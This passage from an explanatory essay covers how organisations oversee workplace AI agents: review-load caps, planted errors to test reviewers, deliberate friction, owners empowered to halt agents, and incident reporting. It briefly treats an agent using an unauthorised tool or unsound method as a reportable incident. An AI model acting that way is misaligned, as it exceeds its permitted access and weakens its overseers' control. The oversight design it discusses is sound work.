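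None of these measures helps a supervisor who has no time to use them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting each person's review load according to the level of risk. The company would monitor how long requests wait, how many each person approves in an hour and how often reviewers catch planted errors. If the load exceeded the limit, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

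Based on the fan-out figures, the kitchen company could take away one of the coordinator's six agents without losing output if she was already spending the full four minutes on each review. If she was rushing reviews in three minutes, the company was getting extra output by skipping checks, and proper review would reduce the average number of agents at work by a quarter, from five to 3.75.

No study has tested whether a cap on agents reduces errors in office work. The case for a cap rests on the arithmetic and on evidence that people miss more when they are busy. Better software may not remove the need for a cap. The dashboard that Long and colleagues tested let developers run more agents but did not significantly improve their sense of control.

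Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep reviewers alert and skilled. Employers could enforce breaks, share long tasks between shifts, and rotate people between supervising AI and doing the same work without it. They could also keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits when the work is approved, and drop targets that reward volume. These ideas come largely from research on other kinds of work, so their effect on people who supervise agents is uncertain. A reviewer who has just rotated in also knows less about the jobs in progress, and rotation requires enough work without AI for people to practise on.

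An employer can test whether review is working by planting known errors. In the ITPro article, Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, suggests that a 99% approval rate probably means people are rubber-stamping. It could also mean that the agent is nearly always right, and the employer can tell which by checking whether reviewers catch the planted errors. Reviewing 20 planted errors a month at four minutes each would take the coordinator 80 minutes. The company would also have to make sure that none of the errors took effect.

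The results can easily become another way to blame reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a prompt open for four minutes before approving it. A company that finds its reviewers catching 40% of planted errors should first look at the prompts and the workload. Managers who know the rate and change nothing can't credibly say they didn't expect the next missed error.

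### The case for friction

Passi and Singh argue that supervising agents requires some deliberate friction, meaning points where people have to stop and can inspect, challenge or halt the work. Product designers usually try to remove such interruptions, but without them an agent may finish before anyone has understood what it is doing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest making people record their own answer before they see the agent's, or asking them at important moments what assumption their approval depends on. If the coordinator had first written down the delivery date from the supplier's email, she would have noticed when the agent proposed a different one.

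But a coordinator who has to work out every date herself doesn't need a scheduling agent. At four minutes each, 100 changes a day would take her six hours and 40 minutes. Passi and Singh acknowledge that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder, and friction may not protect anyone if people can switch it off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted automated review because permission prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

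The disagreement is mostly about which changes to slow down for review. Suppose only five of the 100 daily changes move a confirmed installation. Careful review of those five would take 20 minutes, and the other 95 could go ahead with automated checks. The company would have to accept some errors among the 95, and a manager should make that choice openly. The manager who chose the rule for selecting the five should also answer for any changes it wrongly leaves out.

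Friction also works better when it makes checking easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that verification has to take less effort than uncritical acceptance. Making the coordinator wait ten seconds before she can click "approve" doesn't help her check anything. A prompt that displays the old date, the new date and the supplier's words could show her the mistake in the same ten seconds.

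### An owner with the power to stop the agent

Many proposals begin by naming a person responsible for each agent. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reported that 69% of a panel of AI experts agreed that holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches, while 25% disagreed. Some of the dissenters thought that talk of new approaches could become a way to avoid accountability. Amit Shah of the software company Instalily.ai said, "True governance starts with a name, not a framework." Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, pointed out that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and remain accountable for the results.

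Naming a person responsible for an agent at least lets staff know whom to contact when a customer calls about a false refund notice, and nobody can claim that the agent belonged to another department. That person also has a reason to ask questions before the agent starts work, because she knows she will have to answer for it.

Those benefits depend on what the named person can do. Suppose the kitchen company writes the coordinator's name beside the scheduling agent and changes nothing else. The agent still reads dates in the American order, the prompt still hides them, and she still has six agents to supervise and a telephone to answer. A missed installation is as likely as before, but the company has decided in advance that she will be blamed for it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, warns against turning employees into "liability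 buffers" who are formally responsible but powerless in practice.

The coordinator needs both time to study the agent's work and authority to act on what she finds. With an hour a day, she might discover that the agent misreads British dates. If she couldn't suspend it or get the prompt changed, she would be responsible for an error she had predicted but could not prevent. If she had the authority but no time, she would never find the problem.

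Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, demand that it redo the work, inspect its trace, and challenge a result before anyone relies on it. They want employers to treat this work as part of the job and provide enough training and staff for it. A company could test the arrangement by asking the owner to suspend the agent on an ordinary workday. If she first needs a director's permission, the director controls the agent.

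The best owner may therefore be someone other than the person who clicks "approve". In the ITPro article, Donna Wilczek of the invoicing-software company Basware argues that "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." On that view, the manager who designed the coordinator's job should own the scheduling agent, and the coordinator should answer only for the decisions she was able to make. Managers would have to spend time understanding the agents they assign and could no longer point to an approval log when something went wrong.

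### Audit rights and incident reports

An owner also needs evidence that the company may not have. The builder may hold the full trace, including what the model received and what the prompt displayed. Passi and Singh advise deployers, before adopting an agent, to secure access to these records, rules on how long the builder keeps them, and a right to independent assessment. A large company can negotiate for these terms, but a kitchen fitter paying £200 a month probably can't. Small customers therefore depend on builders offering the same terms to everyone.

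Organisations should also decide in advance what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh would include cases where the agent used an unauthorised tool or an unsound method, even if the result looked fine. This matters because companies learn little from one another's failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that public databases mostly contain harms that were already public, while companies keep quiet about the subtler failures they find internally, partly to protect their reputations.

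Suppose another of the builder's customers had noticed an ambiguous date a month earlier and corrected it in time. Reporting it might have taken ten minutes and would have given the builder a reason to change the prompt for all its customers, including the kitchen company. But an employee who expects a report to count against her has good reason to correct the date without reporting it.
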